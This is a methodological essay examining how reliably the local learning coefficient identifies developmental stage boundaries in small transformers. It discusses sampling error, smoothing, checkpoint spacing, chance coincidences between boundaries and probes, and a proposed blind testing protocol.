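The figure of 62 would apply if researchers drew fresh random numbers at every checkpoint. Hoogland and colleagues instead reset the seed each time. Neighboring checkpoints are similar networks, so they respond to the same batches and noise in similar ways, and much of the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of

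$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.99, the slope error in the example falls from 62 to about 6.

This is a sound way to compare neighboring checkpoints, but they can still share an error. If the error is constant throughout training, it raises or lowers the whole curve without moving the boundaries. But the network's response to the same noise can change as it trains, which would produce a gradual drift that looks like development.

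For example, suppose the true LLC stays at 100 while one group of parameters' contribution falls from 80 to 20 and another's rises from 20 to 80. Suppose also that this sequence of random numbers makes the estimate 3% too high for the first group and 3% too low for the second. The estimated LLC then falls smoothly from 101.8 to 98.2. Fitting a smooth curve wouldn't remove this false decline, which is more than twice as large as the fall in LM3.

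Hoogland and colleagues compared curves with reused and varying seeds. The overall shape was the same, and varying the seeds made the curve noticeably rougher only toward the end of training. A large shared error is therefore unlikely, but the comparison is weaker evidence about changes of one or two units, which are hard to see in a plot of the whole run.

A better check is to compute several complete curves, each using its own seed at every checkpoint. Each curve keeps the benefit of reusing a seed, and the spread of boundary dates between curves shows how much the shared error affects those dates. Five such curves for the regression transformer would take up to 360 CPU hours.

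### How smoothing moves and merges boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which nearby points tend to have similar values. Its settings control how quickly the fitted curve can bend. Smoothing with a *Gaussian kernel* has a similar effect and is easier to calculate. It replaces each value with a weighted average of nearby values, and the kernel's standard deviation $s$ sets how far the average reaches.

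Smoothing leaves a symmetric peak in place but moves a lopsided one. Suppose the LLC rises with slope $a$ up to a sharp corner and then falls with slope $-b$. If $x$ is the distance from the corner in log time and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the smoothed slope is

$$a-(a+b)\,\Phi(x/s).$$

It reaches zero where $\Phi(x/s)=a/(a+b)$. If the rise is steeper than the fall, this point comes after the corner, so smoothing delays the boundary.

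The mean slopes before and after the regression transformer's boundary at step 40,000 are about 40 and −11. If the curve had a sharp corner there with these slopes, smoothing with a kernel of $s=0.1$ would move the peak to about step 43,400, and $s=0.2$ would move it to about 47,000. The real curve probably bends more gradually, which would make the shift smaller.

Smoothing can also erase a short stage. LM3 is vulnerable because its slight fall lies between two longer rises. The mean slopes for LM2, LM3 and LM4 are about 11, −6 and 12 in log time. The table shows the effect of smoothing a curve that has these slopes, each held constant within its stage.

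| Kernel width $s$ | Width in steps near 7,400 | Fall starts | Fall ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | 0 | 6,500 | 8,500 |
| 0.05 | 370 | 6,650 | 8,300 |
| 0.10 | 740 | 6,800 | 8,100 |
| 0.14 | 1,040 | no fall | no fall |

As the kernel widens, the two boundaries move toward each other. At a width of 0.14 the curve rises throughout, with a near-plateau around step 7,400. The program would then report one boundary instead of two, or none if the tolerance was strict. With too little smoothing, it would report too many boundaries, because noise creates extra peaks and troughs.

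The same trade-off affects essential dynamics. For the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues used 5,000 checkpoints, one every 100 steps. They smoothed the PC scores with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation grew from 15 during LR1 to 60 halfway through LR2. They don't give a unit, but it is presumably checkpoints, since a kernel of 15 steps would have almost no effect on points 100 steps apart.

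The kernel's standard deviation was therefore about 1,500 steps during LR1, which lasted only 1,000 steps. Only ten checkpoints fell in that stage, compared with about 40 in the LLC schedule, which has far fewer checkpoints overall. The form at step 2,500 comes 1,500 steps after its paired boundary, so smoothing could account for the whole gap. By the middle of LR2, the standard deviation was about 6,000 steps, similar to the 5,500-step gap between the next form and its boundary. If the kernel stayed that wide, smoothing would not easily explain the 19,900-step gap at the boundary after that.

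### Corners that disappear with more checkpoints

Sparse checkpoints can also make a gradual turn look sudden, because plotting programs usually join the points with straight lines. If a path follows a half-circle and the checkpoints divide it into three equal parts, the plotted line turns by 60 degrees at each interior checkpoint. With 18 equal parts, it turns by only 10 degrees at each one and looks like a curve.

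Hoogland and colleagues think checkpoint spacing caused the sharp point that appears in Olsson and colleagues' PCA plots around the time induction heads form. In the small language model, which has more checkpoints, the corresponding feature is a rounded turn, the vertex of the first form. They warn that logarithmic spacing can have the same effect if it leaves too few checkpoints near an important change. But they compared two different sets of models, so showing directly that spacing caused the sharp point would require plotting one of Olsson and colleagues' own training runs with more checkpoints.

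Checkpoint spacing matters for forms because a cusp can take the place of a vertex. Cusps are identified by abrupt changes in direction, which sparse checkpoints can also create. Adding checkpoints around an apparent cusp helps test whether it is real. A corner caused by sparse sampling will become rounder, while a real cusp will stay sharp if the smoothing is narrow enough to preserve it.

### Measuring the uncertainty of a boundary

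The simplest precaution is to save checkpoints more often early in training, when a fixed number of steps covers a larger share of the run so far. For a run of 50,000 steps, one could save every step up to 50 and then increase the interval so that each checkpoint comes 2% later than the last. This takes about 400 checkpoints, fewer than the 500 in the language model's main series. About 195 of them fall in LM1, up from 9, and 13 fall in LM3, down from 20. The model is small enough that all 5,000 saved checkpoints take up only about 67 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter.

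If a possible boundary falls in a gap, researchers can retrain from the last checkpoint before it and save more often. *Influence Dynamics* dealt with Pythia's gaps by training a new copy, but restarting from a saved state takes less compute. On the hardware used for the language model, 1,000 steps take about 7 minutes. Estimating the LLC takes longer. If the reported 200 GPU hours covered 500 checkpoints, each one took 24 minutes. It therefore makes sense to estimate a coarse curve first and then add checkpoints only where the slope approaches zero.

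To follow the original path, a restarted run needs the parameters, the optimizer's internal state, the position in the training data and the state of the random number generator. Optimizers such as Adam keep two running averages for every parameter, so a complete saved state is about three times as large as the parameters alone. Researchers can check the restarted run by continuing it to the next original checkpoint and comparing the two networks. If the networks differ substantially, the new checkpoints belong to a different training run.

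Another check is to thin the series and repeat the analysis. The language model's 100-step series can be divided into ten series with 1,000 steps between checkpoints, one starting at step 0, the next at step 100, and so on. If LM3 appears in only a few of them, a spacing of 1,000 steps is too coarse to detect it reliably. If its boundaries appear in all ten but at different steps, the spread shows how much their estimated locations depend on where the checkpoints fall.

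The kernel's width should stay the same in training time when the series is thinned. If the width is counted in checkpoints, keeping every tenth checkpoint also makes the smoothing ten times as wide, so the test mixes the effects of sparser checkpoints and wider smoothing. Thinning can't reveal errors that all the estimates share, so researchers should also rerun the estimates with new sampling seeds. They should also repeat the analysis with several smoothing widths and tolerances.

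The final result should be an interval for each boundary. For a peak or trough, a rough estimate of the uncertainty is

$$\delta(\log t)\approx\frac{\text{error of the slope}}{\text{change in slope per unit of log time}}.$$

If the slope falls from 10 to −10 while the training step grows by 50%, it changes by about 49 per unit of log time. Dividing a slope error of 5 by this rate gives an error of about 10% in the boundary's date, so a boundary at step 40,000 could easily be off by 4,000 steps. The error is larger when the curve bends more gently. This calculation fails at a near-plateau, where the slope approaches zero and then moves away again, so researchers have to estimate the error from the spread between repeated analyses.

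One convention is to give the range that contains the middle 68% of the dates, from the 16th to the 84th percentile. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, where they map the internal representations of trained and untrained networks onto a plane. They mark the border between the two regions as a band where the share belonging to the trained region lies between 16% and 84%. Unlike a single line, a band shows where the data cannot separate the two sides.

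Researchers should also report how often the analysis found each stage boundary. If a boundary appears in six of ten thinned series and the six dates are close together, an interval based on those six would look precise even though the analysis found no boundary in the other four.

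## Circular reasoning and independent tests

Researchers usually defend a stage boundary by pointing to something else that changed in the network at about the same step. This is good evidence only if the match could easily have failed, and a search for coinciding changes can succeed even when the boundaries are arbitrary. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the 2025 revision of their 2024 paper, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues placed the boundaries with the LLC curve and then searched for changes in behavior and internal structure that coincided with them. They call the result suggestive evidence that degeneracy and development are linked, which is more cautious than the 2024 version, where they set out to validate that the stages were "genuine."

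### Choosing probes after seeing the boundaries

Suppose a researcher draws a boundary at step 6,500, measures 30 quantities, and reports only the two that change near that step. Readers see two confirmations and don't learn about the other 28 quantities. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they write that a stage is easy to isolate with the right measure, such as the bigram score, but that "these post-hoc metrics depend on knowing that the stage exists."

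Some of their probes are less exposed to this problem than others. The in-context learning, prefix-matching and composition scores came from earlier studies of induction heads, and the researchers copied the architecture of those studies to compare results. They had little room to tailor these probes to the LLC curve. But they designed the bigram and n-gram scores themselves, and found the collapse of the regression transformer's normalization weights while looking for changes.

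Dating changes by stage can also favor the boundaries. For the language model, the paper mostly reports the stage in which a probe changed. For example, it reports that the prefix-matching score rises during LM4, which would still be true if the rise began at step 10,000, 1,500 steps after the nearest boundary. The paper gives more dates in training steps for the regression transformer, and two of that model's four boundaries have no dated change in behavior nearby.

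Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing the probes, and the rule for dating each one, before anyone sees the LLC curve, and then reporting every probe whether or not its date matches the curve. Those who already have probes can refine them on one training run and apply them unchanged to others.

Repeat runs also allow a sharper test. If a boundary and a change in behavior are linked, a run that reaches the boundary late should also show the change late. Suppose LM2 ends at a different step in each of five runs. If the timing of the rise in previous-token attention were unrelated to the end of LM2, the probability that both would rank the runs in the same order is $1/5!$, or 0.8%. This test works only if the steps differ between runs by more than their uncertainty. The regression runs are too similar, so researchers would have to move the boundaries deliberately, for instance by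 changing the batch size.

### How many matches chance produces

Suppose a change counts as a match if it comes within 15% of a boundary. Each boundary then has a window that covers

$$\ln\frac{1.15}{0.85}\approx 0.302$$

units of log time. The language model's four windows would cover 1.209 units, but those around 6,500 and 8,500 overlap slightly, which leaves 1.175. The period from step 100 to step 50,000 is $\ln 500\approx 6.215$ units long, so the windows cover 18.9% of it. If ten unrelated events fall at random in log time, the probability of at least one match is

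$$1-(1-0.189)^{10}\approx 88\%.$$

| Matches among ten unrelated events | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.6% |

One or two matches out of ten are therefore almost no evidence, and a researcher would need five for the p-value to fall below the usual 5% threshold. Measuring in ordinary time hardly changes this, because the windows then cover 19.3% of the run.

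The assumption that events are spread over the whole period matters more. Fairly early in training, small networks learn most of what researchers can recognize. If the ten events all fall between steps 500 and 20,000, the windows cover 32% of the available log time. The probability of at least one match rises to 98%, and the probability of five or more matches rises from 2.6% to 18%.

A closer match is stronger evidence, and the bigram score reaches its minimum at the same 100-step checkpoint as the first boundary. Windows of 100 steps on either side of the four boundaries cover 4.7% of log time, so a chance match this close would be fairly surprising for a probe chosen in advance. If the probe were instead picked as the best of ten, a match this close would occur by chance 38% of the time.

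The calculation also assumes that the ten events are independent, but many of the probes are not. At step 900, the bigram score stops falling, the positional embeddings start to matter, and the n-gram scores start to improve. All three would happen if the network began to use more than the current token. The chance that all three match a boundary is 0.7% if they are independent events, but 19% if they are measurements of one event.

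A *shift test* allows for both clustering and dependence. The researcher slides the whole set of event dates along the log-time axis by a random amount, wraps dates that run off the end back to the beginning, and counts the matches again. Repeating this many times shows how often a set of events with the same spacing would match the boundaries equally well. Events that occurred together stay together, so the test does not treat three measurements of the same change as independent evidence.

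### Adjusting the tolerance to fit known events

A researcher can also keep the probes fixed and change the boundaries. Someone who already knows that something happened at step 23,000 may be tempted to loosen the tolerance for plateaus until a boundary appears there.

The 2024 version shows how easily this could happen. In one table, Hoogland and colleagues list the regression transformer's four extra candidate boundaries alongside changes in behavior and structure. The candidate at 23,000 coincides with the point where the network stops gaining more from the later examples in a sequence. They present these candidates only as possible substages, and nothing suggests that they tuned the main tolerance to fit known events. But in the same table they label the published boundary at 320,000 a "near plateau," so the distinction between main boundaries and candidates is not entirely clear.

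Doubling the number of boundaries makes chance matches much more likely. Windows of ±15% around the four main boundaries cover 14% of the range from step 100 to step 500,000 on a log scale. Adding the four candidate boundaries raises this to 28%. At least five of ten unrelated events would match by chance 0.8% of the time with the four main boundaries and 12% of the time with all eight.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing the tolerance on one group of runs and applying it unchanged to another. With only one run, they can plot the number of matches at every tolerance next to the number expected by chance. If they have already picked the tolerance that gave the best fit, they have to repeat that selection in the shift test by trying the same range of tolerances on each shifted set of events and keeping the best result for each set.

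### Treating indicators from one run as independent

Hoogland and colleagues counted a form near the end of a stage as "further evidence for the correctness of the boundary," but the forms and the LLC curve came from the same training runs. If an unusual series of batches moved the parameters quickly for a while, the path through function space might turn and the LLC might shift at the same time. The two methods would then agree because of something peculiar to that run.

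The size of this effect depends on how strongly the indicators are related. If each has probability $p$ of matching a known event by chance, and the matches have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both match is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p=0.19$, the joint probability is 3.6% if the indicators are independent, 11% if their correlation is 0.5, and 19% if the second indicator adds no information to the first.

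Agreement within one run is still useful for checking the measurements. If faulty SGLD chains produced a false plateau, there would be no reason to expect the network's outputs to turn at the same step. But the agreement can't show whether the stage would appear in another run, or whether the change in the outputs caused the change in the LLC.

The scoring was also one-sided. A form near a boundary counted as evidence for the boundary, but the absence of a form at steps 900 and 8,500 did not count as evidence against the boundaries there. A fair test would score both outcomes. It would also include runs in which the researchers changed something that should move the boundary, and check whether both indicators moved by the same amount.

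### What the repeat runs establish

Hoogland and colleagues trained five copies of each example model with different random seeds. All five language models showed stages LM1 to LM4, and all five regression transformers showed LR1 to LR5, with very little variation. This is the best evidence that the boundaries do not depend on a particular initialization or ordering of the data.

Five runs are still a small sample. If only 55% of all possible runs showed a stage, there would be a 5% chance that all five did. If one of the five was the run that originally defined the stages, only four are new, and the 55% drops to 47%. In three of the five language models, LM5 split into further stages. That result is compatible with a split in 15% to 95% of runs, so researchers can conclude almost nothing from it about whether the split is typical.

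Using slightly different sampling settings, Wang and colleagues found repeat runs of the language model in which the whole-network LLC never fell, so the five-out-of-five result is weaker evidence for LM3 than it appears. In the revision, one appendix says that the five regression runs had different initializations, and another says that the models started from the same one. The second statement may refer to the networks trained on fixed lists of rules. If it applies to the main runs, their close agreement is less impressive.

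Repetition also can't expose an error that every run shares. All the runs within each setting used the same kind of data, checkpoint schedule and smoothing method. Van der Wal and colleagues found boundaries in Pythia at similar steps in most model sizes, but a steady drift in the weights could have produced them.

The evidence is weakest for the final stages. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in behavior or structure during LM5, which takes up 66% of the language model's training, or during LR5, which takes up 36% of the regression transformer's. But the language model's loss fell by 0.34 in LM5, almost as much as the 0.40 in LM4 and more than the 0.18 in LM3. Later work on individual heads found that some changed function between step 8,500 and the end of training, so the original probes probably missed part of what happened.

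The researchers explain that their probes may miss some changes and that other changes may be too small to affect the LLC. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they could excuse any result, because researchers could attribute a boundary without a known event to inadequate probes and dismiss an event without a boundary as too small. To make the claim testable, they have to say in advance which events are large enough to produce a boundary, and count it as a failure if one of those events doesn't.

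### The one-layer network

The probes, which don't depend on the LLC, are good evidence that the one-layer and two-layer language models went through the same change at step 900. The shared vocabulary, data and training settings probably determine when the change happens.

The match with the LLC curve is less convincing because in the one-layer model the change falls on the second boundary, not the first. Predicting from the two-layer model that the first plateau marks the end of bigram learning would have wrongly placed the change at step 400. The looser prediction that some plateau would lie near the change was correct, but it was easier to satisfy.

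Hoogland and colleagues point out that the unexplained fall in the one-layer model's LLC and the fall in LM3 both come just before a bump in the loss. If the two falls have the same cause, that cause cannot be the formation of an induction circuit, which needs heads in two different layers.

The one-layer model could also serve as a control for the later boundaries, because it should not have boundaries that depend on induction. If its LLC curve turned near steps 8,500 and 17,000, the corresponding boundaries in the two-layer model would need another explanation.

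### Curvature as a rival indicator

The 2024 version says that the Hessian statistics reveal two of the regression transformer's four boundaries, while the revision says they reveal only one. Both versions describe the same turning points in the curvature, at about steps 20,000 and 120,000, so the measurements apparently stayed the same and the standard for a match changed. The turn at 120,000 is close to the boundary at 126,000, but the one at 20,000 is close only to the candidate at 23,000, which appears when the tolerance is looser.

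Since the LLC supplied the boundaries in this comparison, it would be fairer to score both measures against events whose timing was determined without either. The regression transformer's behavior changes at about steps 1,000, 4,000, 23,000, 75,000 and 130,000. Two of the four LLC boundaries fall inside 15% windows around these steps, as do both turns in the curvature.

That is too little evidence to prefer the Hessian. The list also leaves out changes in internal structure, where the LLC may do better. Hoogland and colleagues report that the stages closely match changes in how narrowly the attention heads focus. Still, the exercise shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference. The researchers also plot the loss and the overall size of the weights, which take much less computation than the LLC. A complete comparison would run the same plateau-finding program on all these curves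 and score each against the same list of events.

### The learning-rate schedule

The regression transformer's learning rate rises linearly until step 250,000, then falls linearly until the end of training. If it starts near zero, it reaches about 16% of its peak by the boundary at step 40,000 and 50% by the one at step 126,000. By the boundary at step 320,000, it has fallen back to 72%.

Stage LR4 therefore coincides with the highest learning rates of the run, and the LLC also falls most in this stage, by 44.1. Large steps make it hard for a network to stay in a narrow region of low loss, so they may push it toward more degenerate parameters. As the learning rate declined, this effect would weaken and the LLC would stop falling. The end of LR4 might then reflect the schedule instead of anything the network had learned. All five seeds used the same schedule, so their agreement doesn't rule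 this out.

Training the same network at a constant rate of 0.0015, the average of the original schedule, could distinguish between several explanations for the boundaries. The size of each Adam update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the sum of the rates up to a given step indicates how far the weights could have moved. If this distance determines the boundaries, those at 126,000 and 320,000 should move to about 64,000 and 370,000. If the number of examples determines them, they should stay where they are. If the falling rate ended LR4, the boundary at the end of that stage should disappear.

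Researchers could also keep the rising and falling schedule but move its peak to step 125,000 and then to step 375,000. If a boundary followed the peak both times, it would almost certainly come from the schedule.

### Networks with known stages

The most direct way to check a boundary-finding method is to apply it to a network whose stages are known from other evidence. In the toy model of superposition that Chen and colleagues studied in 2023, the weights show which polygon the network has formed at each checkpoint, so researchers can tell without the LLC when it moved from one arrangement to another. Hoogland and colleagues note that these transitions appear as sudden changes in the estimated LLC. This result is encouraging, but the test is an easy one because many of the transitions are also visible as drops in the loss.

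Linear networks allow a more exact test. In a network with three separate pairs of parameters, each pair learns one pattern, as in the earlier two-parameter example. The formulas give the time when each pattern is half learned. They also give the estimate that SGLD should return if the loss near each resting point is nearly quadratic and the sampler uses the language model's settings.

| Pattern strength $s$ | Half learned at time | Estimated LLC contribution before learning | After learning | True contribution after learning |
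|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9.2 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 17.7 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

The estimates are far from the true values, and they are negative at first because the network starts near a saddle. But the curve has the right shape. Apart from the flat stretches at the beginning and end, it should level off between times 5.3 and 8.1 and again between 10.3 and 15.5. A good method should report one boundary in each interval and none elsewhere. Researchers could then add noise, remove checkpoints and widen the smoothing to see when the method starts to fail.

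Researchers should also test the method on a network without stages. If the network learns hundreds of patterns whose strengths are close together, the transitions overlap and the curve should rise without leveling off. A method that still divides this run into five stages would probably do so for any run.

Neither example tests the stages in which the LLC falls, because deep linear networks learn increasingly complex solutions and the usual Bayesian transitions also raise the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues describe stages with a falling LLC as an open problem for theory. They note that a lower LLC at the same loss would reduce the free energy, but they would not expect an ideal Bayesian learner to settle first on the more complex of two equally accurate solutions.

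Rescaling the weights could provide another test with a known answer. In the regression transformer, doubling the last normalization weights and biases while halving the output weights that multiply them leaves the predictions unchanged. The true LLC also stays the same, because this is only a change of coordinates. The SGLD estimate may change, since the sampler adds noise of the same size to every parameter. During training, the normalization weights shrink in LR3 and LR4. If rescaling them by a similar amount changed the estimate by 12 or more, the shrinkage could account for the whole fall in the estimate during LR3 without any change in degeneracy.

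### Blocking or moving a change

Every test so far checks whether events coincide, but an intervention can show that one depends on another. If a structure produces a boundary, preventing the structure from forming should remove the boundary, and delaying the structure should delay the boundary.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) studied masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. Early in training, some attention heads abruptly began to connect grammatically related words. Two measures of the model's complexity spiked at the same time, which is why Hoogland and colleagues cite this work. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also changed the training loss to encourage or discourage this kind of attention. They found that the model needed it to develop its grammatical abilities, but that briefly suppressing it improved the final model.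 The attention pattern therefore affected later learning and did not merely accompany it.

In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues held selected activations fixed throughout training, which let them supply one part of the induction mechanism from the start and observe how the rest developed. They found that three smaller circuits interact to produce the sudden formation of induction heads. So an abrupt change can depend on several parts that develop at different speeds, which fits the early composition between heads in the language model.

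Neither study used LLC boundaries, but researchers could adapt both studies' methods to test them. They could retrain the language model with a penalty on previous-token attention in its first layer, which should block the usual induction circuit. The boundary at step 900 should still appear, because bigrams don't require this circuit. If the boundaries at 8,500 and 17,000 also still appeared, they would not depend on induction. Since any penalty might disturb training, a control run should have an equally strong penalty on an unrelated pattern, such as attention to the token five places back.

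Changing the data is less intrusive. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, temporarily giving more weight to induction patterns made induction heads form at about step 5,000 instead of 7,000. An LLC curve for each copy of the network would show whether the nearby boundaries also moved and whether earlier ones stayed in place.

Published results on when induction heads form can also supply predictions before the experiment starts. Aoyama and colleagues' law implies that doubling the length of each text multiplies the number of updates by $2^{-0.62}$, or 0.65. If the boundary at 8,500 marks the start of induction heads, it should move to about 5,500. Muşat and colleagues found that the time grows with the square of the context length in their simplified task, which would put the boundary at about 34,000. Both results come from settings that differ from the language model,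 so both predictions could be wrong, but they are far enough apart that even a rough measurement could rule one out.

Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work. One difficulty is that several changes may contribute to the same fall in the LLC, as they acknowledge for the regression transformer.

### A blind protocol

Researchers can prevent most of these problems by having one group place the boundaries and another date the changes. One workable design has six steps.

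1. Use existing runs to choose every setting, including the sampling parameters, smoothing, tolerance and checkpoint schedule.
2. Publish a list of probes, an automatic rule for dating each one, and the width of the matching window. State which changes should produce a boundary and which should not.
3. Train new networks with different seeds, context lengths and learning-rate schedules. Include one-layer networks as controls.
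4. Give the checkpoints to two teams. One estimates the LLC and places boundaries without seeing the probes. The other runs the probes without seeing the LLC curves.
5. Have both teams submit their dates before either sees the other's.
6. Count the matches, the boundaries without events and the events without boundaries, and compare the totals with those from the shift test.

The team that estimates the LLC shouldn't know which networks are controls and which were trained on altered data. Otherwise it might judge a doubtful sampling run differently depending on the result it expects. If chains diverge, the team should replace them according to a rule it wrote down beforehand.

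Ten independent events would be enough to detect a strong relationship. With windows that cover 19% of log time, five matches would be significant at the 5% level. If boundaries coincided with 60% of the listed events, the experiment would find at least five matches 83% of the time. At 40%, it would do so only 37% of the time, so detecting a weaker relationship would require more events. The events would have to come from several kinds of network, because one small model doesn't go through ten unrelated changes.

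The compute required is modest for models of this size. Training an additional language model takes about 1.5 TPU hours, and estimating its LLC curve with the reduced number of chains takes about 2 more. Twenty runs would therefore take around 70 TPU hours, plus the time to run the probes.

The scoring should include a simple baseline, such as four boundaries spaced evenly in log time. For the language model, these would fall at about steps 350, 1,200, 4,200 and 14,400. If they matched the events as well as the LLC boundaries did, the LLC curve would not have helped to date the stages.
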